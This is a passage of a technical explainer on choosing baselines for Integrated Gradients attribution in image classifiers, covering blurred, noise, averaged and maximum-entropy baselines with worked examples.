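At σ = 20, the blurred picture still gives 89% of the original output, so the attributions explain only the remaining 0.09. About 79% of each half's attribution also falls within 20 pixels of the boundary, although the model gives those pixels no extra weight. Tan predicted this loss for baselines that carry information about the input.

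The equal split of 0.425 in the last row depends on the object filling exactly half of the picture. If the object fills a tenth, the mean brightness rises to 0.815, and the object gets 0.765 while the background gets 0.085. The output is still 0.85, and the model still compares the same two averages. The attributions change only because the object's size changes the baseline.

For some models, no value of σ helps. With mirrored borders, blurring an image spreads its brightness around but leaves the average unchanged. A classifier that separates day from night photographs purely by average brightness would therefore give the same output for an image and its blurred copy at any σ. Its attributions would add up to zero, with positive scores for pixels on one side of their local average cancelling negative scores for pixels on the other.

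### Blurred inputs and networks trained on blur

The difference factor also shrinks when the explained image is itself blurred. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) tested this in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* on ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with standard types of damage added. IG with a blurred baseline failed to mark meaningful features in images with Gaussian or out-of-focus blur. They use this failure to argue for a baseline computed by making the network unlearn the image.

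The evidence is example images without a score, but the arithmetic supports it. Blurring a sharp edge with σ = 20 creates a baseline that differs from the original by up to 50% of the contrast. If the photograph already has a blur of σ = 10, the baseline differs by at most about 18%, and not at all at the middle of the edge. Fine texture can't make up for this because the first blur has already removed it. A network may still classify the photograph correctly from its broad shapes, which the baseline shares.

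Developers often add altered copies of the training images, including blurred ones, so that the network learns to cope with them. Choi and colleagues also write that networks trained in this way can be at least as confident about a blurred baseline as about the original image. By completeness, the attributions would then add up to zero or less, even for a confident and correct prediction.

They state this without reporting an experiment that isolates it. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) offers indirect support, reporting that training with colour distortion, noise and blur makes networks depend substantially less on texture. A blur that removes texture therefore removes less of what such a network relies on. The finding doesn't establish how confident the network is at σ = 20, but users can check by running it once on the baseline.

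### Blur Integrated Gradients

Ordinary IG with a blurred baseline fades the sharp image in over the blurred one, so every blend between the two contains all the fine detail, only fainter. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) proposes Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), which instead gradually reduces the blur, from a very blurred copy to the sharp image.

Let L(t) be the image at blur level t, where t = 2σ². Blur IG follows each pixel as t falls from its maximum to zero:

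$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i = \int_{t_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial f(L(t))}{\partial L_i(t)}\,\frac{\partial L_i(t)}{\partial t}\,dt$$

The first factor is the slope of the network's output with respect to pixel i at that level of blur. The second is the rate at which the pixel changes, which takes the place of the fixed difference factor. Since Gaussian blur spreads brightness in the same way that heat spreads through a solid, this rate follows the diffusion equation:

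$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \frac{1}{4}\nabla^2 L$$

The symbol ∇² is the Laplacian, which measures how much a pixel differs from the average of its neighbors. Applying it to a blurred image is a standard way to detect the edges of features of a particular size. Blur IG therefore multiplies the slopes by a different edge picture at each level of blur, while ordinary IG uses the same edge picture for the whole path.

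This shows users how coarse the features behind a prediction are, which a single map doesn't. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution arose as σ fell from 6 to 3. For "Maltese dog", most of it arose as σ fell from 3 to 0, presumably because telling dog breeds apart takes fine detail. Xu and colleagues note that the bridges and dogs fill similar shares of their photographs, so object size alone doesn't explain the difference.

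Flat areas remain a problem. The middle of the whale's back changes only while the blur is wide enough to reach its edges, so it gets attribution only if the network responds to the image at that level of blur. Over the range of blur that matters for the Maltese dog, an even patch more than 9 pixels (3σ) from any edge would change by at most about 0.1% of the contrast. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours shape, while ordinary IG favours colours that contrast with its baseline. On a photograph of a baboon, IG with a greyscale copy as its baseline highlighted the pink face and bottom, while Blur IG highlighted the outline of the head and limbs.

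### The end of the blur path is still a baseline

Blur IG's path starts from the most blurred image, which serves as a baseline even though Xu and colleagues present the method as removing the need to choose one. They say that the maximum blur should be large enough to leave an "information-less" image. Blur IG satisfies completeness, as IG does, so its attributions add up to f(x) − f(L(t_max)), a total that depends on the most blurred image, L(t_max), just as IG's total depends on its baseline. That image contains the leftover patterns calculated above if the maximum blur is finite, and is the mean colour if the blur is unlimited.

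The choice of maximum σ matters less in Blur IG than the choice of σ for a Blurred baseline does in ordinary IG. Raising σ in a Blurred baseline changes every blend on the straight line, whereas raising the maximum in Blur IG only adds a stretch to the start of the path. If the network's output hardly changes over that stretch, the total attribution hardly changes either. For the bridge, whose attribution mostly arises below σ = 6, maximums of 50 and 100 would probably give similar maps. A network that responds to average colour or broad layout would be more sensitive to the choice.

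Xu and colleagues' main argument for the blur path is that the images along it satisfy causality, an axiom of scale-space theory, which studies images at different levels of blur. Causality requires that a local peak in brightness never becomes brighter and a local dip never becomes darker as the blur increases. They cite a theorem that Gaussian blur is the only smoothing operation that meets this axiom along with requirements of symmetry and consistency across scales. Fading an image into random noise breaks the axiom by creating new peaks and dips, and in their examples a noise baseline produced spurious spots outside the object.

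Leakage concerns what a blur fails to remove from an image. Causality limits what the blur can add, but this guarantee covers only brightness patterns, not the network's reaction to them. Xu and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 classes and looked at the last incorrect label the network gave along the path. For lemons, the most common was "ping-pong ball". Their method blurs a sound recording as a picture of its frequencies. As the blur increased on a violin recording, the prediction changed from violin to synthesizer, singing bowl, sine wave and finally silence.

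They take such labels as a sign that the path is natural. In a standard hierarchy of word meanings, the labels' average distance from the correct one was 8.59, compared with 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. But the ping-pong balls show that the network can classify a blurred input as a different object, and the attribution then partly reflects the difference between a lemon and a ball.

Measurements by Choi and colleagues also suggest that blurring does more than remove evidence for the predicted class. If that were all it did, the network's confidence should rise steadily as the image sharpens. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when confidence rises at every step. Across six networks, Blur IG scored between 0.27 and 0.88 and standard IG between 0.28 and 0.88. Blur IG scored higher on two networks, lower on three and the same on one. It trailed by the most on ViT-B-16,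 a vision transformer, where it scored 0.27 and standard IG scored 0.71.

When Xu and colleagues compared maps with areas marked by people, Blur IG improved the maps modestly. On 9,684 ImageNet photographs, Blur IG scored 0.738 on AUC, a measure of how well a map ranks pixels inside the marked area above those outside it, while IG with a black baseline scored 0.710. On 141 retinal photographs, the AUC scores were almost equal (0.831 and 0.828), and Blur IG did worse on F1, a measure of overlap, than IG with either a black or a noise baseline.

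Xu and colleagues examined a container that the network classified as "eggnog". Blur IG highlighted the printed label, while IG with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. The network classified containers of similar shape and colour without the printed label as "water jug", which is more direct evidence that it used the label, as the Blur IG map suggested. However, a printed label is also full of the edges that Blur IG favours.

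### Coarse to fine without a blurred baseline

A path can add broad structure before fine detail without starting from a blurred image. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this from a black baseline in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They use singular value decomposition to split the difference between image and baseline, in each colour channel, into simple patterns ordered by size. The path adds the largest patterns first, which in photographs tend to be broad shapes. A setting ω controls how much the additions overlap. The researchers use ω = 0.4. At ω = 1, all the patterns grow together and the method becomes ordinary IG.

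They designed the method to reduce the noisy gradients that ordinary IG collects along its straight line. When they compared paths, they also found that Blur IG tended to highlight object silhouettes. Their main score, DiffID, rewards a map if adding its highest-ranked pixels quickly restores the network's confidence and removing them quickly lowers it. The ImageNet results were:

| Network | IG, black baseline | Blur IG | Spectral IG |
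|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |

Blur IG did better in some other tests, including one on photographs of pets with ResNet18. The most useful comparison is between the first and last columns, because both methods start from black. On ResNet18, the score more than doubled when only the order in which detail appears was changed. Some of Blur IG's advantage over ordinary IG may therefore come from its path, and these scores are not evidence that a blurred image is a better stand-in for missing information.

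Spectral IG does not settle the choice of baseline either, and Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline among its limitations. A black pixel can now receive some attribution, because the partial sums of patterns may move it away from black before the last patterns bring it back. But its total change is still zero, so the two movements cancel exactly if the slope stays the same throughout. With a linear model, every black pixel therefore still gets a score of zero.

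Google Cloud's *BlurBaselineConfig*, a setting for its explanation tools, cites Blur IG as its motivation but follows a straight path from the most blurred image to the input. It is therefore ordinary IG with a Blurred baseline, and the scale-space argument for Blur IG's path does not apply. Users set the blur width with max_blur_sigma, and if they leave it empty, Google Cloud uses a black baseline.

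## Noise and averaged baselines, and the limit on avoiding disappearance

The Maximum Distance and Blurred baselines leak because they are computed from the image being explained. A baseline of pure random noise is generated without that image, so it cannot contain the image's outline. Sturmfels and colleagues used noise mainly to avoid the Blurred baseline's bias towards edges, but it might also avoid both disappearance and leakage.

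### Static, dynamic, deterministic and stochastic baselines

Haug and colleagues sort baselines in two ways. A baseline method is static if it gives every input the same baseline, and dynamic if different inputs can get different ones. It is deterministic if repeated runs on the same input always produce the same baseline, and stochastic if they can produce different ones. The last column of the table, which is not part of their scheme, shows whether the image being explained affects the baseline or the odds of drawing it.

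| Baseline | Haug and colleagues' labels | Depends on the explained image? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | static, deterministic | no |
| Maximum Distance | dynamic, deterministic | yes |
| Blurred | dynamic, stochastic | yes |
| Gaussian noise around the image | dynamic, stochastic | yes |
| Uniform noise | dynamic, stochastic | no |
| Average of a random training sample | static, stochastic | no |

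A dynamic baseline does not necessarily leak information about the input. Uniform noise counts as dynamic only because each image gets a fresh draw, and that draw would have been just as likely for any other image. The label for blur is also odd, since Gaussian blur involves no randomness. It may reflect the use of tabular data, where columns have no natural neighbours, so each row was blurred under 1,000 different column orders and the results were averaged.

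### Noise that ignores the image

The uniform baseline sets each value to a random number between 0 and 1. A mid-range value has a 10% chance of being within 0.05 of its baseline value, because the range of near matches is 0.1 wide. For pure black or white the chance is 5%, because half of that range lies outside the permitted values. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so if they were all mid-range, about 26,800 would have a difference factor smaller than 0.05.

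Uniform noise therefore scatters the disappearance over the image. A black baseline removes the killer whale's whole back from the map, while uniform noise almost erases one in twenty of the values there, and the rest can still show the shape.

*XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019), which introduces a method that scores regions instead of single pixels, raises two objections to random baselines. The map changes with every run, and the random differences can create patterns that have nothing to do with the network. For example, two neighbouring values of 0.5 might get baseline values of 0.48 and 0.98. Their difference factors are then 0.02 and −0.48, even if the network treats the two values identically.

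Noise can also imitate real data. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) explains models that detect depression from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. One baseline it uses is Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data, which keeps the general statistics of a recording but disrupts its patterns over time. The noise does not depend on the recording being explained, so it leaks no information about that recording.

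### Noise centred on the image

The Gaussian baseline that Sturmfels and colleagues propose does depend on the explained image, because it adds noise to it:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here ε is a random number drawn separately for each value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The distribution is truncated to the valid range, so the baseline approaches uniform noise as σ grows.

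A small σ causes both problems. With σ = 0.1, the baseline is a grainy copy of the photograph, and the baseline for a mid-range pixel value has a 38% chance of falling within 0.05 of that value, almost four times the chance with uniform noise.

A larger σ reduces both problems. Sturmfels and colleagues used σ = 1 in their numerical comparison. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the baseline looks like uniform noise, but it averages 0.46 over a black area and 0.54 over a white one. Averaging about 300 values from each area would usually show which one was black.

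### Expected gradients

The grain of a random baseline suggests an obvious remedy, which is to draw many baselines and average the maps. A distribution D then takes the place of the single baseline. Instead of assuming that a missing pixel is black, the explanation treats its value as unknown and considers everything that D could produce. Erion and colleagues introduced this as expected gradients (EG) in 2019:

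$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average over random draws, here of a baseline x' from D and a position α on the line from x' to the input. Many software packages offer essentially the same calculation under the name Gradient SHAP.

The formula also saves computing time. A full IG map for each of 200 baselines, with 50 blends per map, would take 10,000 gradient calculations. Erion and colleagues pair each baseline with a single random blend, so k samples take only k calculations:

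$$\widehat{\mathrm{EG}}_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} (x_i - x'^{\,j}_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'^{\,j} + \alpha^j(x - x'^{\,j})\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

On synthetic data with 60 features, they found that attributions settled after 100 to 200 samples. They used 200 samples for ImageNet photographs, while Sturmfels and colleagues used 500. Geiger and colleagues averaged over 50 training images in their medical comparison.

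These numbers are close to the 20 to 300 gradient calculations that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend for IG with one baseline, but they give less accurate results. Sturmfels and colleagues observed that EG approaches the correct total more slowly than IG. EG's random error shrinks with the square root of k, so halving the error takes four times as many samples.

Erion and colleagues also use EG during training to penalise attributions they consider undesirable. One sample per image is enough for this, because the errors average out over the many training images.

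Completeness survives the averaging in a new form. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, show that several of IG's axioms have counterparts for a distribution of baselines, including this one:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[f(x')\big]$$

When attributions are averaged over many baselines, they explain the difference between the output and the average output for those baselines. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) discusses a case in which a bank wants to know why its new forecast differs from its previous one. If the bank averages over many plausible earlier inputs, the attributions explain the gap between the new forecast and an expected forecast, rather than the gap between the two forecasts it actually made.

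### Training images as baselines

D can be uniform noise, but Erion and colleagues draw baselines from the training images. Sturmfels and colleagues justify this by noting that supervised learning already assumes that training and test images come from the same distribution, so the training set provides samples of what an unknown image might look like. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also tend to have similar values, a pattern that independent noise lacks.

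Each such baseline is a real photograph, unlike a black square or noise. But blending two photographs produces a double exposure, and the network's training data probably contained none.

Every training image contains signal, so none meets Sundararajan and colleagues' requirement that a baseline have no signal. The network's average output across these images may still meet the near-zero rule. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of similar size, so an accurate network gives each class an average probability of about 0.001. In a balanced two-class task, the average is about 0.5, and the attributions explain only how far the prediction exceeds that average.

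*FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another variant of IG, says that expected gradients (EG) depends less on any one baseline and gives more stable results. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) objects that EG weights every baseline equally, regardless of its relevance to the explained image, and proposes weights that depend on the image. These weights may improve the maps, but they make the distribution of baselines depend on the explained image again, so it can leak information about that image.

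### What averaging does in a linear model

A linear model shows most clearly what averaging can and cannot repair. Suppose the output is a constant plus the sum of w_i x_i over all features. The slope for feature i is then w_i everywhere, so a single baseline gives an attribution of w_i(x_i − x'_i). The average over all baselines is:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x'_i]\big)$$

When attributions are averaged over a distribution of baselines, the resulting map depends only on the distribution's mean. Uniform noise has a mean of 0.5, so averaging over it gives exactly the same map as a single mid-grey baseline. Averaging over training images gives the same map as using their mean as the baseline, which Sarpong and Commey describe as a uniform grey image for ImageNet. Pixels that match the mean baseline value therefore still disappear from the map.

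In a linear model, expected gradients gives a pixel zero attribution when its value equals the training mean at that position. Erion and colleagues' claim that the method "avoids forcing a particular pixel value to be unimportant" is therefore false for linear models. The claim is safer for nonlinear models, because their slopes vary from one baseline to another, so the positive and negative differences between the pixel and its baseline values need not cancel at the mean.

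Kapishnikov and colleagues try to avoid both randomness and blind spots by combining maps from a black and a white baseline. They argue that every pixel then gets the same total weight, because |x − 0| + |x − 1| = 1 for any x between 0 and 1. The equation is correct, but IG uses signed differences, which add up to 2x − 1. This sum is zero for a mid-grey pixel, so its two attributions cancel in a linear model. In the running example, where f = max(0, b − o), o = 0.05 and b = 0.9, averaging the black and white maps gives 0.45 to the object and 0.40 to the background, the same scores as a mid-grey baseline gives.

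### Averaging in a nonlinear model

The model in the running example has a kink where the object and the background are equally bright, so averaging over uniform noise does not reproduce its mid-grey map. Integrating over all values of o' and b' gives the exact averages. The table gives the object's attribution for two shades of the object, with the background at 0.9 in both.

| Baseline | Object at 0.05 | Object at 0.45 |
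|---|---|---|
| Mid-grey | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Uniform noise, averaged | 0.36 | −0.0007 |
| Maximum Distance | 0.44 | 0.17 |

Averaging works well for the nearly black object. The background gets a score of 0.32, and the two scores add up to 0.68, which is the output of 0.85 minus the model's average output of 0.17 on noise. But an object with a brightness of 0.45 gets a score of almost zero, although the output depends on it as much as on the background. The kink has only moved the blind spot from 0.5 to about 0.45.

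Such a blind spot is expected when increasing feature i never lowers the output and D does not depend on the explained image. If x_i = 0, no baseline value can be smaller, so every difference is zero or negative, and the averaged attribution is too. If x_i = 1, the averaged attribution is zero or positive. If the averaged attribution changes continuously as x_i goes from 0 to 1, it must be zero somewhere. The same argument holds with the signs reversed for a feature whose increase never raises the output, such as the object's brightness here.

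A model can avoid this limit if a feature raises the output in some images and lowers it in others, or if the attribution jumps as the image changes. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG with a single fixed baseline changes at a bounded rate if the model's gradient does, but that this can fail in networks with kinks.

### The link to SmoothGrad

If the noise is centred on the image and not truncated, the mean baseline value equals x_i, so every feature of a linear model gets an attribution of w_i(x_i − x_i) = 0. In the running example with σ = 0.1, both attributions are also practically zero, although the output is 0.85, because the noise almost never reaches the model's kink.

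By completeness, this version of EG explains how far the output stands above its average over noisy copies of the same image. For a smooth model and small σ, each attribution is approximately:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

The second derivative measures how quickly the slope changes, so a feature that raises the output at a steady rate gets no attribution, however steep the rate. Truncation restores some attribution, but only near the ends of the range. With σ = 0.1 in a linear model, black values get −0.08w_i, white values get 0.08w_i, and mid-range values get close to zero.

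Sturmfels and colleagues use the Gaussian baseline to connect EG with SmoothGrad, a method for cleaning up noisy maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) average the gradients from many noisy copies of an image. They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that the maps changed little beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey note that if the gradients keep their signs, this average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

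The published derivation of the connection contains a sign error. Sturmfels and colleagues start correctly from x' = x + ε but then multiply the gradient by +ε. The difference factor in IG is x − x', which equals −ε, so the formula should be:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The published formula reverses the sign of every expected attribution. The error doesn't average out, even though the noise ε is as likely to be positive as negative, because the same ε also appears inside the gradient. For example, take the one-variable model f(x) = x² at x = 0. Its average output over noisy copies is σ², so completeness requires a total attribution of 0 − σ² = −σ². The corrected formula gives −σ², while the published one gives +σ². The paper's heat maps plot absolute values, so a reversed sign would not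 be visible in them.

Sturmfels and colleagues compare EG with a variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies each gradient by the noisy pixel value, x_i + ε_i. They call the two methods "quite similar" and list two differences, which are this multiplier and SmoothGrad's use of only the noisy end of each line. The multiplier matters more than they suggest, as we can see by splitting the variant into two parts:

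$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] = x_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Only the noise term on the far right resembles EG, and it has the opposite sign. In a linear model that term is zero, so the variant gives w_i x_i where EG gives 0. Smilkov and colleagues consider w_i x_i a sensible measure of a feature's contribution, and IG gives the same result with a black baseline.

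### Every continuous rule has a blind value

A more general limit applies to single baselines. The argument is elementary and our own. Take one value of the image, x_i, and hold all the others fixed. Let r(t) be the baseline value that a method assigns when x_i = t. If the baseline must be a valid image, r(t) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose also that r is continuous, so that a small change in the pixel never causes a jump in its baseline value. Now consider the gap between the two:

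$$h(t) = r(t) - t, \qquad h(0) = r(0) \ge 0, \qquad h(1) = r(1) - 1 \le 0$$

A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, so r has a fixed point, a value c with r(c) = c. A pixel with the value c matches its baseline, so its attribution disappears.

For a constant-colour baseline, c is that colour. A photographic negative, r(t) = 1 − t, has its fixed point at mid-grey. With the Blurred baseline, c is the weighted average of the surrounding pixels. A noise image becomes a fixed baseline once the software has sampled it, so each position has its own blind value.

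Any single baseline that meets Tan's requirement of not depending on the input has a constant r, so every feature has a blind value within the valid range, whatever that constant is.

### Ways around the limit

A baseline method can avoid disappearance by making r jump, as the Maximum Distance rule does at mid-grey. For every difference to be at least δ in size, h has to pass from δ or more to −δ or less without taking any value in between, so r must jump by at least 2δ. The Maximum Distance baseline guarantees δ = 0.5, the most any rule can achieve, because no valid value is further than 0.5 from mid-grey. Its jump from 1 to 0 is the smallest that allows this guarantee.

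A rule that jumps also has to depend on the image, so its baseline must reveal something about the image, though it may reveal only a little. For example, we could use a black baseline but turn it white wherever the image is darker than 0.1. The baseline then differs from the image by at least 0.1 everywhere and reveals only which values are very dark. On the killer whale, though, those values trace the black parts of the body, so the baseline marks exactly the pixels that the rule keeps from disappearing.

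The other way to avoid this is to choose baseline values outside the valid range. If every baseline value is −0.5, no pixel can match it and nothing leaks. But no image contains such values, so the baseline is out of distribution (OOD). Black pixels are affected most, because their value rises from −0.5 to 0 and stays below the valid range until the end of the line. Their attribution therefore depends almost entirely on how the network responds to inputs that no image could produce.

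Untruncated noise causes a milder form of this problem. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise in SmoothGrad's maps, up to 12.6% in its experiment, to samples outside the valid range.

### How much the limit matters

The argument proves that a blind value exists, but users may be able to tolerate one. Averaging over uniform noise restores attribution to the killer whale's black pixels, because black is as far as possible from the mean of 0.5. It would do less for a grey elephant, since in a linear model values between 0.45 and 0.55 get at most a tenth of the attribution that black gets. On MNIST, where most values are close to 0 or 1, a blind spot at mid-grey would affect few pixels.

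The argument also leaves open how much a baseline has to leak. If we draw uniform noise but exclude values within 0.05 of the pixel's own, every draw differs from the image by at least 0.05. Each draw reveals at most about 0.15 bits per value, compared with up to one bit for the Maximum Distance baseline, and would look like plain noise to a person. Averaging over many such draws would still give mid-grey pixels zero attribution in a linear model, so the guarantee holds only for single draws.

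Leakage alone also does not make an attribution wrong. Completeness holds even when the baseline shows the object's whole outline, and leakage affects the total attribution only if the model responds to the leaked information.

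## Baselines that leave the model's prediction undecided

A baseline that reveals no information about the explained image can still be informative to the network. Tan therefore asks whether a baseline should be uninformative with respect to human viewers, the data or the model.

Black images and random noise are uninformative to people, who see nothing in them. The average of the training images is uninformative relative to the data, because it contains nothing that distinguishes one training image from another. A baseline is uninformative to the model if the model's output favors no class. Tan argues that most baselines were chosen with human viewers in mind and hardly any with the model in mind.

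An image that looks empty to a viewer can still be informative to a classifier. Tan's example is a classifier that separates black images from white ones, for which a black image perfectly represents one class.

The same thing happens with ordinary networks. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Baseline Computation for Attribution Methods Based on Interpolated Inputs*, gave a black image to VGG19, a network with 1,000 ImageNet classes. A uniform prediction would give each class a probability of 0.001. VGG19 gave 0.076 to "matchstick", 0.057 to "nematode" (a type of worm) and 0.03 to "digital clock". The paper's text also puts the highest probability at 0.76, but this looks like a misprint for 0.076.

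VGG19's prediction for a black image is only mildly skewed, and for nearly every class the image still meets Sundararajan and colleagues' rule that the baseline should score near zero. But that rule applies only to the class being explained, while an undecided prediction requires equal scores for all classes. The two requirements almost agree when there are 1,000 classes, because an undecided model gives each class 0.001, but they conflict when there are two, because it gives each class 0.5.

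A baseline that leaves the model undecided can also be informative when one class is rare in the data. If 1% of the patients in a dataset have a disease, the sensible prediction with no information about a patient is 1%. Moving from 1% to 50% multiplies the odds of disease by 99, so a patient record that leaves the model undecided would contain strong evidence of disease.

### The maximum entropy baseline

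Tan measures indecision with entropy and chooses the input that maximises it:

$$x' = \arg\max_{u} H(p(u)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Here p(u) is the list of probabilities the model gives to its K classes for an input u. The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log K, only when every class has probability 1/K. For 1,000 classes, the maximum is about 6.91 with natural logarithms.

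Tan finds the baseline by gradient ascent. The search starts from some image, calculates how the entropy would respond to a small change in each pixel, moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The effect of each class score s_k (the network's output before the conversion to probabilities) is

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial s_k} = -p_k\,(\log p_k + H)$$

Since −H is the average log-probability, the search pushes down the scores of classes whose log-probability is above this average and pushes up the others. This push disappears when all classes are equally probable. It also nearly disappears when the network is almost certain of one class, so a search that starts from a confidently classified photograph may start slowly.

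Tan uses two versions of this baseline. In one, each pixel can take its own value. In the other, all pixels share the same value, which reduces the search to trying single shades but may not produce equal probabilities.

Tan correctly claims two main advantages. The baseline does not depend on the input being explained, and one search per model serves all its predictions. But because the baseline is fixed, the limit in the previous section still applies, so every pixel has a value at which its attribution is zero.

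Tan also argues that the baseline reflects correlations between features, because the search uses a model that has learned them from the data. This argument is weaker. A classifier learns to separate its classes, so following its gradients won't necessarily produce a realistic image.

The last claimed advantage is that the maximum entropy baseline passes a 2019 test by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues. The test adds a constant to every pixel and adjusts the network's first layer to cancel it, so the predictions don't change and the explanations shouldn't either. The maximum entropy baseline passes because the entropy peak shifts with the images, while an all-zeros baseline stays at zero and fails.

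When Tan added a cross-shaped pattern instead of a constant, the explanations changed, even with a shifted baseline. Tan concludes that the adjusted network is effectively a new model, but the formula for IG does not support this. If the first layer cancels a pattern s exactly, then f_new(x + s) = f(x) for every image. Adding s to both the image and the baseline leaves the difference factors and the slopes unchanged, so the attributions stay the same for any pattern. The entropy peak also moves by s. The pattern is a problem only for the single-shade version, because a plain image with a cross added to it no longer has a single shade.

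### Tan's experiments on toy data and MNIST

Real images don't come with a correct explanation, so Tan first made small tabular datasets whose labels depend on known features. Each dataset had 10,000 rows, 80% of them for training, and a two-layer network learned to predict the labels with 100% accuracy. The correct explanation assigns 1 to every feature that determines the label and 0 to the rest. Tan ran IG from every single-value baseline in the valid range and measured how far each explanation was from the correct one.

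The error was lowest near the value where the network's entropy peaked. The zero, black, white and random baselines all had clearly larger errors.

This result fits Tan's theory, but the design of the experiment favours it. Tan's example rows contain only 0s and 1s, and the main results are for the row in which every feature is 0. A zero baseline is identical to that row, so every attribution is zero whatever the network does. Tan reports consistent results for other rows, but a zero baseline still matches every feature that is 0. A baseline between 0 and 1 avoids these matches, and a network that distinguishes 0s from 1s is likely to be most uncertain somewhere in that range. The experiment therefore cannot show whether a low error comes from avoiding matches or from the network's uncertainty at the baseline.

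For MNIST, Tan had to construct a substitute for the correct explanation, using a vote of 17 attribution methods that gave more weight to those that did better in an ablation test. Tan then tried all single-shade baselines on 100 random test images per network and recorded which shade gave the IG map that best agreed with the vote.

For both a fully connected network and a convolutional network, the best shade was almost the same as the shade where entropy peaked, and both were close to zero. Tan had rescaled the pixel values to run from −0.42 to 2.82, so zero was a dark grey, 13% of the way from black to white. Those limits match the usual scaling for MNIST, which sets the dataset's average brightness to zero. The results therefore fit the idea that a good baseline is neutral relative to the data just as well as the idea that it leaves the model undecided.

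Zero might be a good baseline for some other reason, so Tan added two networks, FC2 and CNN2, whose entropy peaks were well away from zero. The match was looser for these networks, as the best shades moved in the same direction as the entropy peak but did not cluster tightly around it.

FC2 is only partly independent evidence, because Tan made it by shifting the data and the first layer of the original fully connected network, as in the test by Kindermans and colleagues. If the shift was exact, FC2 produces the same IG maps as the original network once the baseline is shifted too, so the best shade should have moved by the same amount. The match was looser than that, which suggests that the vote itself changed. This is plausible because some of the 17 methods multiply gradients by pixel values and so depend on where zero lies. CNN2 is therefore the main independent evidence, and it supports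 only a rough link between high entropy and a good baseline.

### The same indecision, different explanations

We can test the definition on the running example, where f = max(0, b − o), o = 0.05 and b = 0.9. Suppose the model has two classes and gives "dark object" a score of f and "no dark object" a score of 0. The probability of "dark object" is then

$$p = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + 1}$$

For the explained image, f = 0.85 and p is about 0.70. If the object is at least as bright as the background, f is 0 and the prediction is 50–50, which has the highest possible entropy for two classes. All four baselines in the table meet this condition. The values in the blurred row are for an object that fills half the picture.

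| Baseline | Prediction at the baseline | Object | Background | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 50–50 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| White | 50–50 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 0.85 |
| Fully blurred | 50–50 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.85 |
| Maximum Distance | 50–50 | 0.436 | 0.414 | 0.85 |

All four baselines maximise the entropy, and their attributions have the same total, but only some of them indicate that the object matters at all. Explaining the probability instead of the score would multiply every attribution by about 0.24, so this difference would remain.

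For any baseline (o', b') that leaves this model undecided, the object's share of the total is

$$\frac{o' - 0.05}{0.85 + o' - b'}$$

This share ranges from −6% with the black baseline to 112% with the white one, and every value in between occurs for some undecided baseline. An undecided output therefore does not determine the explanation. Gradient ascent on the entropy does not determine it either. The entropy is already at its maximum at each of the four baselines, so a search that starts from one of them stops immediately, and the starting image becomes the baseline.

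The definition rules out some baselines. With the earlier variant f = |b − o|, the model's prediction is no longer undecided at the Maximum Distance baseline. But every single-shade image still qualifies, and the object's attribution can be anything from −0.05 to 0.95.

Large networks probably have far more inputs that leave the prediction undecided. Requiring equal probabilities for 1,000 classes sets 999 conditions, while a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. If one image meets these conditions, we would generally expect about 267,000 independent ways to change it slightly while keeping the probabilities equal.

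### Photographs that leave the model undecided

Some images that leave the model's prediction undecided may look like ordinary photographs, because small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in the model's output. Suppose the predicted class leads by 10 points, the image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and changing any one of them by a small amount changes the lead by 0.01 times that amount. Shifting every value by 0.007 in whichever direction reduces the lead would then eliminate it. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that shift is less than two brightness levels, which a viewer would hardly notice.

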